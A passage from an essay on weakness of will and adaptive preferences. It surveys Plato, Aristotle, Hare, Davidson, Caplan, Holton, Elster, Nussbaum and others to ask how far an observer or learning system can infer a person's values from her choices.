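Pasnau concludes that the argument rules out weakness of will only in people wise enough to see all value as one kind of thing every time they make a choice. He finds a shorter argument earlier in the dialogue, at 352b–c, that does not rely on pleasure. Socrates and Protagoras agree there that knowledge is too fine a thing to be powerless, so anyone who acts badly did not truly know better. But this argument does not rule out acting against a mere belief, such as the belief that sleep is better, and most people have only belief, not knowledge, most of the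 time. Read this way, the dialogue does not conflict with Aristotle's complaint that a general denial of weakness of will contradicts the plain facts.

### How an appearance leads to a choice

Storey describes the Socratic account of a lapse in three stages. Ordinarily, a person correctly believes that it is better not to eat the cake. When the cake arrives, its appearance leads him to believe that eating it is better, and he eats it. Soon afterwards he returns to his original belief and regrets eating it. The appearance is not itself a belief. A distant tower looks small even to someone who knows its height, and someone who measures pleasures can likewise know the true size of a pleasure that still looks large. If the appearance were the false belief itself, it could not explain why the person formed that belief when the cake arrived.

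Storey acknowledges that a person who goes through these stages has simply changed his mind. This is an obvious difficulty, because people who give in to temptation often report a struggle. A common reply is that the struggle is rapid wavering. The person believes that he should eat the cake, then that he shouldn't, then that he should, and eats it while he believes he should. The reply has some support in the text, since Socrates says that appearances make people change their minds. But it requires the person to think eating is best at the moment of the first bite, and many people would say that this is false of them.

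Obdrzalek, in *Evaluative Illusion in Plato's Protagoras*, suggests that near pleasures look bigger because people picture them more vividly, enjoy contemplating these vivid pictures, and mistake this enjoyment for a sign of how good the pleasure will be. Her explanation does not appeal to irrational desires. Blackson, in *Early Thinking about Likings and Dislikings*, thinks Socrates needs to rule out such desires and has not done so. On his reading, the argument assumes, without stating it, that when pleasure overcomes someone, the desire comes from a belief. Blackson says ordinary people should deny this. If the woman's urge to scroll does not come from a belief about how good scrolling is, correcting her beliefs may not change the urge.

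"Ignorance" may also mean more than miscalculation. Liu (2022), in *Ignorance in Plato's Protagoras*, argues that it is a flaw in the structure of the soul, in which inferior parts rule those that ought to rule them, and that false beliefs about particular situations are one of its marks. Although this reading still includes false belief, it gives less support to modelling bad choices as arithmetic mistakes.

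### Hare's argument from sincerity

The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a Socratic conclusion in the 1950s without relying on pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reconstructs his argument. Hare holds that the function of a judgement such as "I ought to go to bed" is to guide conduct, and that it can do so only by entailing an answer to the question "What shall I do?" The answer has to be a command that the person addresses to herself, "Let me go to bed," because a description of the facts does not answer the question.

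Anyone who assents to a judgement must also assent to what it entails, so if the woman thinks she ought to go to bed, she assents to the command to go to bed. Hare then claims that sincerely assenting to a command addressed to oneself involves carrying it out, if the time for it has come and one is physically and psychologically able. So if she could go to bed but stays up, she did not really think she ought to go. On his view, what she does settles what she judged best among the options open to her, which is a stronger claim than that conduct is good evidence of people's principles.

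He explains apparent exceptions in two ways. Some people are unable to do what they think they ought to do, such as Medea, whom he takes to be helpless against her emotions. Others are paying lip service when they say "I know I really ought to", and mean only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say they ought to.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave a famous counterexample. At a college dinner, he takes two segments of an ice-cream dessert that has only one for each person. He may be going against his principles, but he does not snatch or gobble. People often give in to temptation, he observes, "with calm and even with finesse". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both of Hare's explanations are sometimes right, but they probably don't cover every case. For example, it seems unlikely that an irresistible force keeps a teacher watching television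 when there are papers to mark.

Hare thought it was worse to deny that judging an action best has any special connection to doing it. Without that connection, failing to do what one thinks best would be no odder than noticing which nearby stone is the roundest and picking up a different one. Since it plainly is odder, he concluded that the connection must always hold. But the connection could normally hold and sometimes fail, and Donald Davidson later tried to work out a position of this kind.

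Hare's argument has the same problem as Rothbard's principle, here because of the word "sincerely". If sincere assent just means assent that leads to action, the claim cannot be false, and an observer learns nothing new from it. If "sincerely" has its ordinary meaning, that the person isn't lying or repeating what others think, the claim is informative, but Austin's dinner is evidence against it.

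Of the two exceptions, lip service gives an observer trying to learn a person's principles a reason to trust what the person does over what they say. Inability is a reason for caution about relying on conduct, because an act that someone could not help does not reveal a principle, and the observer needs some way to identify such acts.

### The gun-to-the-head test

The economist Bryan Caplan, who had defended unacted preferences against Rothbard, proposed a way to tell preferences from constraints in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), a paper on psychiatry. Consumer theory explains what people do by their preferences and by constraints on what they can do. Caplan argues that most of what psychiatrists call mental illness is a matter of preference. On this account, an alcoholic has an unusually strong taste for alcohol compared with other goods. In doubtful cases, Caplan asks whether a change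 of incentives alone would change the behaviour. If an alcoholic would stop drinking with a gun to his head, he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man, by contrast, could not walk under any threat. When the gun makes no difference, Caplan thinks it highly likely, though not certain, that the person faces a real constraint.

He adds that incentives milder than a gun are usually enough to change behaviour. He cites research finding that people buy noticeably less of hard drugs when the price rises, and treatment programmes in which a high percentage of heavy users gave up drugs or alcohol for a moderate payment. He remarks that expressing regret, as some alcoholics do when they say they wish they could stop, is an excellent way to avoid punishment and disapproval. He allows that a model of conflicting selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit,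 but not a hardened addict who only wants others to leave him alone.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected that flu and depression look much alike, since people with either one lie in bed, miss work and can't concentrate. Caplan answered in Bet On It's *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that physical illness can change both what people are able to do and what they want to do. When Caplan is sick, he can't bench-press as much, and he doesn't feel like trying either.

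In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), Alexander replies that people with flu don't care that they can bench-press less, and that other conditions don't cause even that loss of ability. He once had a form of shingles that causes severe itching without a visible rash. He would have stopped scratching at gunpoint, so by Caplan's test he had merely acquired a preference for scratching. A person with a migraine would likewise go into a bright, noisy room at gunpoint, so by the same test migraine would be a preference for lying in the dark.

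The strongest part of Alexander's reply is that the gun adds a new motive to the decision. He supposes, as a simplification, that the brain compares the strengths of competing motives and acts on the strongest. Alice has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, which gives her a motive of strength 100 to attend. Just before she leaves, a migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in a dark room, and she misses the wedding. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, fear of death would have added a motive of strength 9,999, and she would have gone. This shows that a large enough new motive can outweigh the migraine, but not that she cared less about the wedding than about lying down when there was no gun.

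Alexander uses "goals" for motives that a person endorses and "urges" for those she would rather not have. In another of his examples, a drinker's wish to stay sober and look after his family starts with a strength of 100, and his urge to drink with a strength of 200. A drug lowers the urge to 180. His motives for sobriety rise to 190 with the help of sober friends, therapy, a warning from his boss, a cash deposit he will lose if he drinks and a book on self-control, so he stops drinking. Then a friend dies and he drops out of his support group. His motives for sobriety fall to 170, the urge returns to 200, and he relapses. An observer who treated each change in his behaviour as a change in what he valued would conclude that he came to care about his family and then stopped caring.

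Alexander admits that the distinction between endorsed and unendorsed desires has grey areas. A gay person in a strict religious community may disown his desires, and a thin person who wants to be thinner may disown ordinary hunger, but it would be strange to count either desire as an illness. He still offers the distinction as a better model than the one between preferences and constraints.

If the drinker would stop at gunpoint, as in Caplan's test, then unlike Hare's Medea, he is able to stop. This rules out one of Hare's two ways of explaining the case away, so Hare could only say that the drinker's judgement against drinking is lip service. The test does not rule out weakness of will, because weak-willed action is free by definition. Caplan's conclusion therefore rests on his claim that alcoholics' regret is for show. Some of it surely is, but the woman with the blocker installed it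 by herself, when she had no one to impress and no penalty to escape.

### What follows for reading values from choices

If nobody acts against their judgement of the moment, the woman's behaviour at midnight shows that she judged the feed to be better at the time. Whether it also shows what she values depends on whether that judgement could be mistaken, and people who deny weakness of will disagree about that.

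Plato's Socrates would say that she makes a mistake when she chooses the feed over sleep at midnight. She still wants the greater good, as she did in the morning, but has misjudged which option offers it. A learner that took her choice at face value would rank the feed above sleep and so include her error in its account of her values. To avoid this, it has to infer both what she cares about and how large she believes each good to be, and the example of the apple that might have been wax showed that one choice isn't enough to infer both. Her morning choice isn't automatically better evidence, because on the Socratic account near goods look too large and distant ones too small, so at breakfast she may underestimate how much she would enjoy the evening.

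The learner would also need to know that the woman has made an error. Socrates makes the normative assumption that a pleasure tonight is worth no more than an equal pleasure tomorrow. If she really does care more about tonight, and would say so after thinking it over, she may have measured correctly. Her clicks would fit Rothbard's explanation, that her ranking changed, just as well as they fit a measurement error.

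If Hare's version of the argument works, a person's conduct reveals which option she thought she ought to take. It doesn't show whether that judgement was sound, because she may sincerely hold a principle that she would give up on reflection, or be mistaken about the facts when she applies it.

An observer can infer people's values directly from their choices only if people always act on their judgement and that judgement is never mistaken. This is a stronger claim than the Socratic denial that people act against their better judgement. Caplan comes close to it in the cases he discusses. On his account, the alcoholic has weighed drink against family and career and has unusual priorities. He suggests that even many delusions are beliefs people hold because they prefer to hold them. The Socratic argument does not support this view, because it explains bad choices by errors of judgement, which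 the view excludes.

The two denials also lead to different predictions. Suppose a screen at midnight showed the woman how she had rated each of her last thirty late nights the following morning. If her trouble is bad measurement, this ought to help, but if she simply prefers the feed, she would glance at the screen and carry on. But she might also read the figures, believe them, agree that she should go to bed, and keep scrolling. A follower of Socrates would have to reply that she had not really taken in the figures, and Caplan would have to reply that she did not mean it when she agreed.

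## Arguments that weakness of will is real, and what it does to the inference

Aristotle thought it obvious that people sometimes act against what they know to be best. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he objects that Socrates' denial of this conflicts with experience, but his own explanation of weak-willed action concedes much of Socrates' view. Later philosophers have tried to concede less. They disagree about whether an observer should trust a person's acts, judgements or plans when these conflict, and some think that a person who breaks a principle through weakness of will can act more wisely than if they had followed it.

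### Aristotle on knowledge that goes unused

Aristotle contrasts weakness of will, which his older translators call "incontinence", with profligacy. The profligate pursues every immediate pleasure because he thinks that is the right way to live, while the weak-willed person does so despite thinking it isn't. Socrates claims that such a person acts from ignorance, but he doesn't consider the act good until passion takes hold of him, so Aristotle asks what kind of ignorance this would be.

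Aristotle answers that people can have knowledge without using it. Someone may know that dry food is good for everybody, and that a certain kind of food is dry, but fail to notice that the food on his plate is of that kind. Aristotle sees nothing strange in acting against knowledge one isn't using. He thinks passion puts people in a condition like sleep, madness or drunkenness. They may still say the right words, and can even recite proofs and verses by the philosopher Empedocles, but much as actors speak their lines or beginners repeat sentences they don't yet understand.

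He also describes the reasoning behind a lapse. A man accepts a general judgement against tasting something, but he also believes that sweet things are pleasant and sees that the thing in front of him is sweet. If he has an appetite for it, the appetite can move his body, and he eats. His desire conflicts with the judgement against tasting, but his belief that sweet things are pleasant doesn't itself contradict it.

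Aristotle then grants that what Socrates wanted to establish "really is the case". In his view, passion overpowers only a person's perception of the particular thing before him, which is not knowledge in the strict sense. He therefore agrees that nobody acts against knowledge that is fully present to his mind. But he insists that the weak-willed person still has the right judgement, just as a drunk man still has his knowledge, and can use it again once the passion passes.

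An observer who sees only behaviour, such as a log of clicks, can sort Aristotle's four characters into only two groups. The profligate and the weak-willed person both stay up late, while the temperate and the continent person would both go to bed. A later chapter of *The Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes the last two, because the temperate person has no bad desires and the continent person has them but isn't swayed.

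On Aristotle's account, the observer should trust the judgement a person makes when calm, and discount what that person does and says while the passion lasts. This requires knowing when someone is calm. The woman's decision to install her website blocker probably qualifies if she made it after a good breakfast, but if she made it in a fit of disgust after a bad night, it may have been as passionate as what she did at midnight.

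### Weakness without loss of control

J. L. Austin describes a diner who gives in to temptation and takes a second segment of ice cream. This is hard to explain as a kind of drunkenness, because the diner is calm. Austin blamed Plato and Aristotle for leading philosophers to confuse giving in to temptation with losing control. A person who loses control acts under compulsion, but the diner took the second segment because he wanted it, and he could have left it.

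The difference affects what an observer can learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Gary Watson's observation that people who act compulsively are trying to get rid of a desire, whereas people normally act to satisfy one. Someone who checks the front door for the tenth time may get only relief from the urge to check. Austin's second helping doesn't show that he thought it best to take two, but it is good evidence that he likes ice cream. The tenth check may not be evidence of anything the person likes.

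Watson doubted that weak-willed people act freely. Christine Tappolet sets out his argument in an encyclopedia article on weakness of will. If a drinker could have resisted another glass, we need to explain why he didn't. He may have chosen not to resist, but then he had changed his mind about what was best. He may have made too little effort because he thought more wasn't worth it, but then he had also changed his mind. Or he may have misjudged how much effort he needed, which is a different fault from weakness of will. Watson concludes that the drinker was unable to resist. On his account, people blame the drinker but excuse the compulsive because normal self-control would have been enough to resist the drinker's desire, and he ought to have developed it.

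The argument assumes that if the drinker was free to try harder, some judgement of his must explain why he didn't, and defenders of weakness of will deny this. An observer who only wants to know what the drinker thinks best does not need to settle the dispute, because on both views he drank without judging that drinking was best. But the observer should not take calm behaviour as a sign that a person approves of what he is doing.

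### Davidson's two judgements

In 1970 Davidson set out to explain how someone could act against her better judgement without being confused or overpowered. He admitted that nobody can prove such actions exist, but he was "absolutely certain" that they do. On his definition, a person acts in a weak-willed way if:

- (a) she acts intentionally;
- (b) she believes that she could do something else instead; and
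- (c) she judges that, all things considered, the other action would be better.

The definition does not mention pleasure or temptation. In Davidson's example, he is in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay there, because his teeth are strong and getting up might spoil his night's sleep. But he feels so strongly that he ought to brush them that he gets up anyway. An observer who assumes that weakness always favours the pleasant option would mistake this for self-control.

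Davidson then states two principles that he finds hard to give up. For any two actions a and b:

- **P1.** Someone who wants to do a more than b, and thinks she is free to do either, will do a intentionally if she does either one intentionally.
- **P2.** Someone who judges a better than b wants to do a more than she wants to do b.

Together, P1 and P2 seem to make weakness of will impossible. They also show how an observer might infer a judgement from an act. The woman scrolled intentionally, believing that she could have gone to bed. By P1, she did not want to go to bed more than she wanted to scroll. By P2, she did not judge that going to bed would be better. The Boltzmann choice model makes P1 probabilistic. A designer who treats the utilities it yields as the person's own judgements of her options is assuming something like P2.

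Davidson keeps both principles and avoids the contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. People start deliberating with judgements that depend on particular considerations, such as "In the light of the fact that she has to be up early, sleep is better than scrolling" and "In the light of the fact that her friends are posting, scrolling is better than sleep". She can accept both without contradicting herself, because neither says which option is better overall. If e stands for everything she takes to be relevant, she can go on to judge:

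In the light of e, sleep is better than scrolling.

This is her judgement "all things considered", and it still states only what her reasons support. It differs from the unconditional judgement:

Sleep is better than scrolling.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the first judgement with one the fictional detective Hercule Poirot might make. Poirot can think that all the evidence he has seen points, on balance, to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard is guilty, perhaps because he wants more evidence.

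P1 and P2 concern only unconditional judgements. A person who judges unconditionally that sleep is better will go to bed, if she acts intentionally and thinks she can. The weak-willed person doesn't make this judgement. She judges that her reasons as a whole favour sleep but then, as Tappolet explains Davidson's view, judges unconditionally that scrolling is better, so she scrolls. The two judgements are logically compatible. Her fault is violating what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to do what they judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to scroll, since her friends are posting, but no reason for letting it outweigh the better reasons she sees for going to bed. Davidson says she cannot fully understand her own action.

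If Davidson is right, an observer can validly infer a judgement from an act, but it is the wrong judgement for learning a person's values. The woman's scrolling shows that she unconditionally judged scrolling better, which is close to Rothbard's claim that an act shows what a person ranked highest at that moment. An observer who wants to know her values should care more about her all-things-considered judgement, which takes all her reasons into account, and on Davidson's view her behaviour doesn't reliably reveal it. His rule would therefore be to trust that judgement over the act.

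### Sam's wine and the pull of a want

In an example from Michael Bratman, Sam is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he needs to get up early with a clear head. A friend points out that Sam's reasons for abstaining seem stronger than his reasons for drinking, and asks how he could have thought it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway.

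Davidson has to say that Sam judges only that his reasons favour abstaining, and has not concluded that abstaining is better. But nothing in the story suggests that Sam is withholding a conclusion, as Poirot does. Davidson is therefore in much the same position as R. M. Hare, who had to deny that people really hold the judgements they profess when they freely act against them. Aristotle might compare Sam to a drunk man reciting lines without understanding them. Yet Sam follows his friend's question, corrects its assumption and gives his reasons, and it is hard to see what more a person could do to show that he understands what he is saying. Because Sam is invented, the example can show only that the description makes sense. Tappolet adds that people hold one another responsible for such acts, which suggests that they regard the acts as free.

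If Sam is possible, P1 or P2 is false. Alfred Mele gives a reason to reject P2. He holds that how strongly a want moves someone can differ from how highly she rates the thing she wants. One cause is nearness, since a reward that seems close can move people more strongly than their considered view of its value would justify.

In the last section's example, the feed was worth 3 to the woman and sleep was worth 5, but on the Socratic account the feed seemed worth 6 at midnight. On Mele's account, she can correctly judge the feed to be worth 3 and still be as motivated as if it were worth 6, so correcting her judgment might not help. Both accounts fit her clicks, and so does a third possibility, that she values the feed at 6. A learner that fits utilities to her behavior will recover how strongly each option motivates her. Working out how she evaluates the options also requires knowing how much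 nearness inflates that motivation.

Critics of Mele ask whether such a person is still acting freely. If a woman is horrified at the thought of doing something and a want makes her do it anyway, she may seem to be controlled by an alien force, which would make her act compelled. This objection is weaker against the feed example, because the woman is not horrified by scrolling, and its pull of 6 is only slightly stronger than sleep's 5. Mele's view also risks separating evaluation from motivation altogether. Bratman remarks that working out what would be best to do would then be no more closely connected with practical reasoning than working out what would be chic. Mele wants to avoid that too, and he needs to claim only that the connection sometimes fails. On his view, an observer would treat an act as evidence of what pulls at someone, and look for further evidence before drawing conclusions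 about her judgement.

Tamar Schapiro (2021) gives the act even less weight as evidence of what a person values. She holds that a weak-willed person has given up deliberating and is letting an instinctive part of herself take over, so she makes no mistake in deliberation. On this view, the woman's scrolling would not express any of her principles. This plausibly describes someone scrolling half asleep, but it seems less true of Sam, who can discuss what he is doing while he does it.

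### When the lapse is better than the judgement

When people's conduct conflicts with what they say they ought to do, an observer should not always go by what they say, although the cases so far may suggest otherwise. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, to the authorities, but he doesn't. Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974, and other philosophers have since used it to argue that people can be right to act against their better judgement. Huck's judgement rested mainly on the property rights of Miss Watson, Jim's owner, and left out his affection for Jim and much else that mattered.

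A helper who followed the simple rule would report Jim. Hare might object that Huck is only repeating what his neighbours would say he ought to do, and doesn't hold the judgement himself. The rule would still fail, because an observer who goes by what people say they ought to do hears the same words in either case. Waiting until Huck had thought everything over would not help either, if he kept leaving out the same considerations. Davidson's rule has the same weakness, because a judgement can take in everything a person believes is relevant and still omit what matters most.

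Huck's example doesn't justify the opposite rule of trusting the act. Readers side with what he does partly because they know that slavery is wrong, and they could not have learned that by watching him. Suppose instead that his friend had murdered someone and was likely to kill again, and that Huck judged he should turn him in but could not bring himself to. His affection would still oppose his judgement, but many people would now trust the judgement. In both versions, his failure to inform shows that he cares about his friend, but not how much weight he would give to that on reflection.

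Aristotle knew of cases like this. In Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, Ulysses persuades Neoptolemus to take part in a deception, but Neoptolemus finds lying so painful that he cannot go through with it. Aristotle says that Neoptolemus deserves praise, and that if abandoning any opinion whatever counts as weakness of will, there must be a good kind of weakness. He also reports a sophists' argument, which he calls fallacious, that folly combined with weakness of will amounts to virtue. A fool judges that good things are bad, and weakness makes him act against his judgment, so he does good.

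Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily relies less on the reader's moral views. Emily has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but each time she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to persevere. Her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her. She therefore has good reason to quit, even if she does so on impulse and against her better judgement. Arpaly says that a person's best judgement "is just another belief", and that quitting fits better with the rest of what Emily believes and wants. Alison McIntyre likewise thinks that people can respond to reasons they have not managed to recognise.

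Traditionalists reply that Emily has still reasoned badly, because she leaves while thinking that the balance of reasons favours staying. They may be right, but an observer trying to find out what she values can still treat her growing unhappiness as evidence about how well chemistry suits her. It is also better evidence than the act of quitting, which would look the same if she had left after one bad morning in the laboratory.

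On Arpaly's view, the observer can't trust either the act or the judgement by default, and has to ask which fits better with everything else the person believes and wants. For the woman with the blocker, that might be the act of using the feed. She may think that evenings online are a waste of time because she grew up among people who said so, when those evenings are her only contact with distant friends. But her clicks would be the same if the feed left her bored and irritable and she had good reason to want it gone.

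### Trusting the resolution

Richard Holton thinks that philosophers have attached the name "weakness of will" to the wrong thing. He accepts that people act against their better judgement, but would reserve the word "akrasia" for that. In his view, people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention that someone forms in order to withstand desires she expects to have later. For example, a man might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because he knows he will feel lazy. He is weak-willed if he then stays at home out of laziness, but not if he stays at home because he has broken his leg.

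*Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao 2017) describes someone who judges that it would be best not to have a second helping of ice cream, but whose attention keeps returning to the freezer. She remembers that she skipped a helping last week and decides that she has earned this one. When she eats it, she is acting on her present judgement, so she is not weak-willed by Davidson's definition, though most people would still say that she had given in. An observer who checks only whether her act matches her present judgement will find nothing wrong.

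McIntyre points out in later work that this gives people a bad incentive. If philosophers reserve their harshest criticism for those who act against their present judgement, a person can escape it by changing her judgement to suit what she is about to do. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to give in and remain clear-headed about one's reasons than to revise one's judgement in this way. It is also more useful to an observer, because Sam's remark that it would be best to abstain is better evidence than an excuse he has just made up for drinking.

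Holton's view suggests trusting the resolution, though not in every case, and the woman's blocker looks like a resolution implemented in software. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than he expected. Holton would not call him weak-willed for drinking, and would blame him for stubbornness if he persisted. Giving up a resolution is weakness only if it is unreasonable, and we cannot determine whether it is unreasonable just by describing the person's behaviour or psychology.

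McIntyre gives the example of a newlywed who has resolved not to look at attractive strangers but takes a second glance at one on the bus. Whether she is weak-willed depends on whether her resolution was sensible, and McIntyre says that anyone who calls her weak-willed has taken a side on that question. An observer who trusts her resolution is therefore making a normative assumption that they cannot infer from her behaviour.

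Yao also thinks that Holton and McIntyre are too quick to treat strength of will as good. She classes it with diligence and efficiency, which people can use for bad ends. Someone in a foul mood may work out the worst thing to do and then do it with great determination. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that a person values what she persists in. Stroud and Svirsky (2025) report in *Notes to Weakness of Will* that other philosophers have questioned whether ordinary speakers use "weakness of will" in Holton's way, and that Holton himself became less sure of it. This dispute about words makes little difference to an observer, because a resolution can be evidence of what someone values whatever philosophers call the failure to keep it.

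### Where the rules disagree

The cases can be compared by asking what a helper would do who followed one rule without exception:

| Rule | Second helping of ice cream | Two days without water | Huck and Jim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the act | Serve it | Hand over the water | Protect Jim |
| Trust the judgement of the moment | Serve it | Hand over the water, if he now thinks it best to drink | Report Jim |
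| Trust the earlier resolution | Refuse it | Withhold the water | Report Jim, if Huck had resolved to |

If the lapse over the ice cream is a mistake and the other two are not, none of the rules gets all three cases right. Favouring calm judgement, as Aristotle does, would not solve the helper's problem either, since Huck may hold his view of property calmly. The only rule left is to trust none of them without further evidence. Judging from these cases, an observer would want to know whether the person was calm when she made her judgement or resolution, what she failed to consider, and whether she changed her mind because she had learned something or because it suited her.

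An observer could ask the woman some of these questions. At midnight she might say that sleep would be better and mean it as fully as Sam does, or she might only be repeating the words, as Aristotle's actors do. She might also say that she has earned another hour after a long day, and the observer would have to decide whether that was her reason for staying up or an excuse.

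## Arguments that preferences differ in origin and in consequence

Suppose the woman with the website blocker uninstalls it and says calmly, at breakfast as well as at midnight, that she would rather have the feed than the sleep. Her act, her judgement and her plan now agree, so she no longer shows weakness of will. Someone might still doubt that a good assistant should bring her the feed. The way she came to prefer it may make the preference poor evidence of what she values, and getting it may harm her or other people.

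### Where the preference may have come from

She may have thought it over and chosen late evening because her friends abroad are awake only then. She may have scrolled every night for so long that she no longer considers doing anything else. She may have moved to a town where she knows nobody, and stopped wanting the company she couldn't have. Advertisers may have persuaded her that people who stay offline get left behind. She may be addicted, and crave the feed without much enjoying it. Evolution may be part of the explanation, if our ancestors did better when they kept track of what their neighbours thought of them. The software that picks her posts may have learned which ones make her want more, in which case the system learning her preference has also helped to produce it.

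These histories can combine, and most of them would leave similar click logs. Knowing a preference's origin also does not settle how much weight it deserves. Huckleberry Finn deliberated using principles he had picked up from his neighbours, so even deliberation, the most respected origin, does not guarantee a sound preference. Aristotle held that people acquire good desires through habit, though habit may seem thoughtless. A preference can also originate in the act of choosing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, most often when their preference had been weak or uncertain. Offering someone a choice in order to learn her preference may therefore help to create it.

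### The fox, the grapes and the brick kiln

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for using people's preferences to decide what they should get. By his own ranking, the fox is no worse off without the grapes, since he doesn't want sour ones. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

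Elster called a preference adaptive when a person unknowingly adjusts what she wants to what is available. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to change her desires, as a Stoic might. Elster thought adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to decide for herself how to live, but his explanation of why was thin.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, offers a fuller one. He argues that adaptation works by covert influence, which he defines as an explanation of the preference that the person is necessarily unaware of. If the fox admitted to himself that he calls the grapes sour because they hang too high, he could hardly go on believing it for that reason. He hasn't decided for himself on a preference whose explanation must stay hidden from him. Someone who plans her own character, by contrast, knows what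 she is doing. Colburn even allows that she might hand herself over to an expert in covert persuasion after failing to change her desires openly. She would still know that she had decided to use the expert's methods, even though the methods themselves would be hidden from her. A user who asks an app to make her enjoy running, and doesn't want to know how it works, would be in a similar position.

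A change in preferences can be troubling even when a person makes it openly. A prisoner may see how few options he has and try to eliminate his desires so that he suffers less. The philosopher David Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, and worries that it would count as character planning under Elster's distinction.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a real woman, Jayamma, who carried bricks on her head at a kiln in southern India for decades. The kiln paid women less than men and promoted only men to better jobs, however long the women had worked there. According to Nussbaum, Jayamma did not protest and seemed not to think this was wrong, because that was how things were. An economist with a record of her choices would find that she accepted the wage every day. Nussbaum concludes that governments need a standard that doesn't depend on people's existing preferences,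 and she proposes a list of things that every person should be able to do and be.

Jayamma may simply have judged, correctly, that complaining was useless, so it is not obvious that anything covert happened to her. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development policy, warns against assuming that deprived people have lost the ability to form their own values. In her 2011 book on adaptive preferences, she defines the troubling ones by their content as well as their history. They are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, they formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give them up under better conditions.

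Khader also distinguishes several ways in which people come to have such preferences. Take a woman who regularly eats too little so that her husband can eat more:

- She may face a forced trade-off. She would like to eat properly, but her husband would throw her out, and she would lose more than food.
- She may be wrong about the facts, and believe that women need much less food than men.
- She may have a distorted view of her own worth in this one respect, and think that she deserves less than he does, while standing up for herself in others.

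An observer who saw only the meals could not tell these cases apart, though they call for different help. Money of her own might free her from the trade-off, but it would not correct a false belief about nutrition. In the forced trade-off, she prefers being hungry at home to being fed and homeless, and nobody could fault her for that, but it does not mean that she prefers to be hungry.

Dale Dorsey replied in 2017 that a preference should not be discounted just because someone has adapted it to her circumstances. A footballer who wrecks her knee might come to love coaching. Her preference would have changed because an option closed, as the fox's did, but few people would want an assistant to disregard it. If Jayamma's acceptance of her wage deserves less weight, the reason must be something else, such as the injustice of the wage or a poor fit with other things she cares about. Preferences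 that involved no adaptation can have the same faults. Dorsey seems right that adaptation is not itself the fault, but an observer can still treat it as a reason to look for one, since people who have adapted to having very little may have had no chance to find out what else they would want.

### When a bad origin counts against a preference

Rejecting a view merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce to show how a belief's origin can still undermine its justification. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species does grow wild there. But you no longer have any justification for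 the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

Unlike a belief, a preference such as a taste for liquorice is neither true nor false. If a pill gave you that taste, you would have nothing to retract. But the origin of a preference can still matter in more than one way.

Many preferences rest on beliefs. If the hungry woman eats little because she believes that women need less food, and she believes this only because her husband's family kept telling her so, then the origin of the belief undercuts both the belief and the preference.

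Origin also affects what an observer can infer. Jayamma's silence about her wage is good evidence that she didn't mind it only if she would probably have spoken up had she minded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman in her position would keep quiet with probability 0.95 if she cared about equal pay, because protest could cost her the job, and with probability 0.99 if she did not. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should then reason:

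odds that she doesn't care = 1 × (0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 1.04

The probability that she doesn't care has risen from 50 per cent to about 51, so her silence is almost worthless as evidence. This is an objection to the observer's inference, not to any preference she has.

Finally, a preference's origin can count against the preference itself if the person would disown it on learning where it came from. This follows from defining values by reflection, since she can reflect on the history of her wants. Preferences that depend on covert influence seem especially likely to be disowned in this way. The footballer, by contrast, could learn exactly how she came to love coaching and still love it.

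### Values that natural selection shaped

Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the reasoning of the pill to morality. Their proponents claim that natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it matched any moral truth. They conclude that these values are unjustified. Dale and Saad explain that some of these arguments are local. Philosophers have used them against the wish for retribution, egoism, and the tendency to rank humans above other animals. Other arguments are global and threaten every moral value at once. On the most sweeping version, a designer could not avoid the problem by telling a machine to follow the true morality instead of human preferences, because choosing that aim is itself a value judgement.

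Dale and Saad do not endorse the sweeping version, and they stress that debunking arguments are highly controversial. These arguments can matter even to someone who defines values by reflection. She may think her values are like the rules of etiquette, which nobody could debunk by showing that different customs might have evolved, because the rules are just the customs. But Dale and Saad give the example of a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, and who would drop the belief if she reflected with full information, including the evolutionary facts. Those facts then count against the belief by her own standard.

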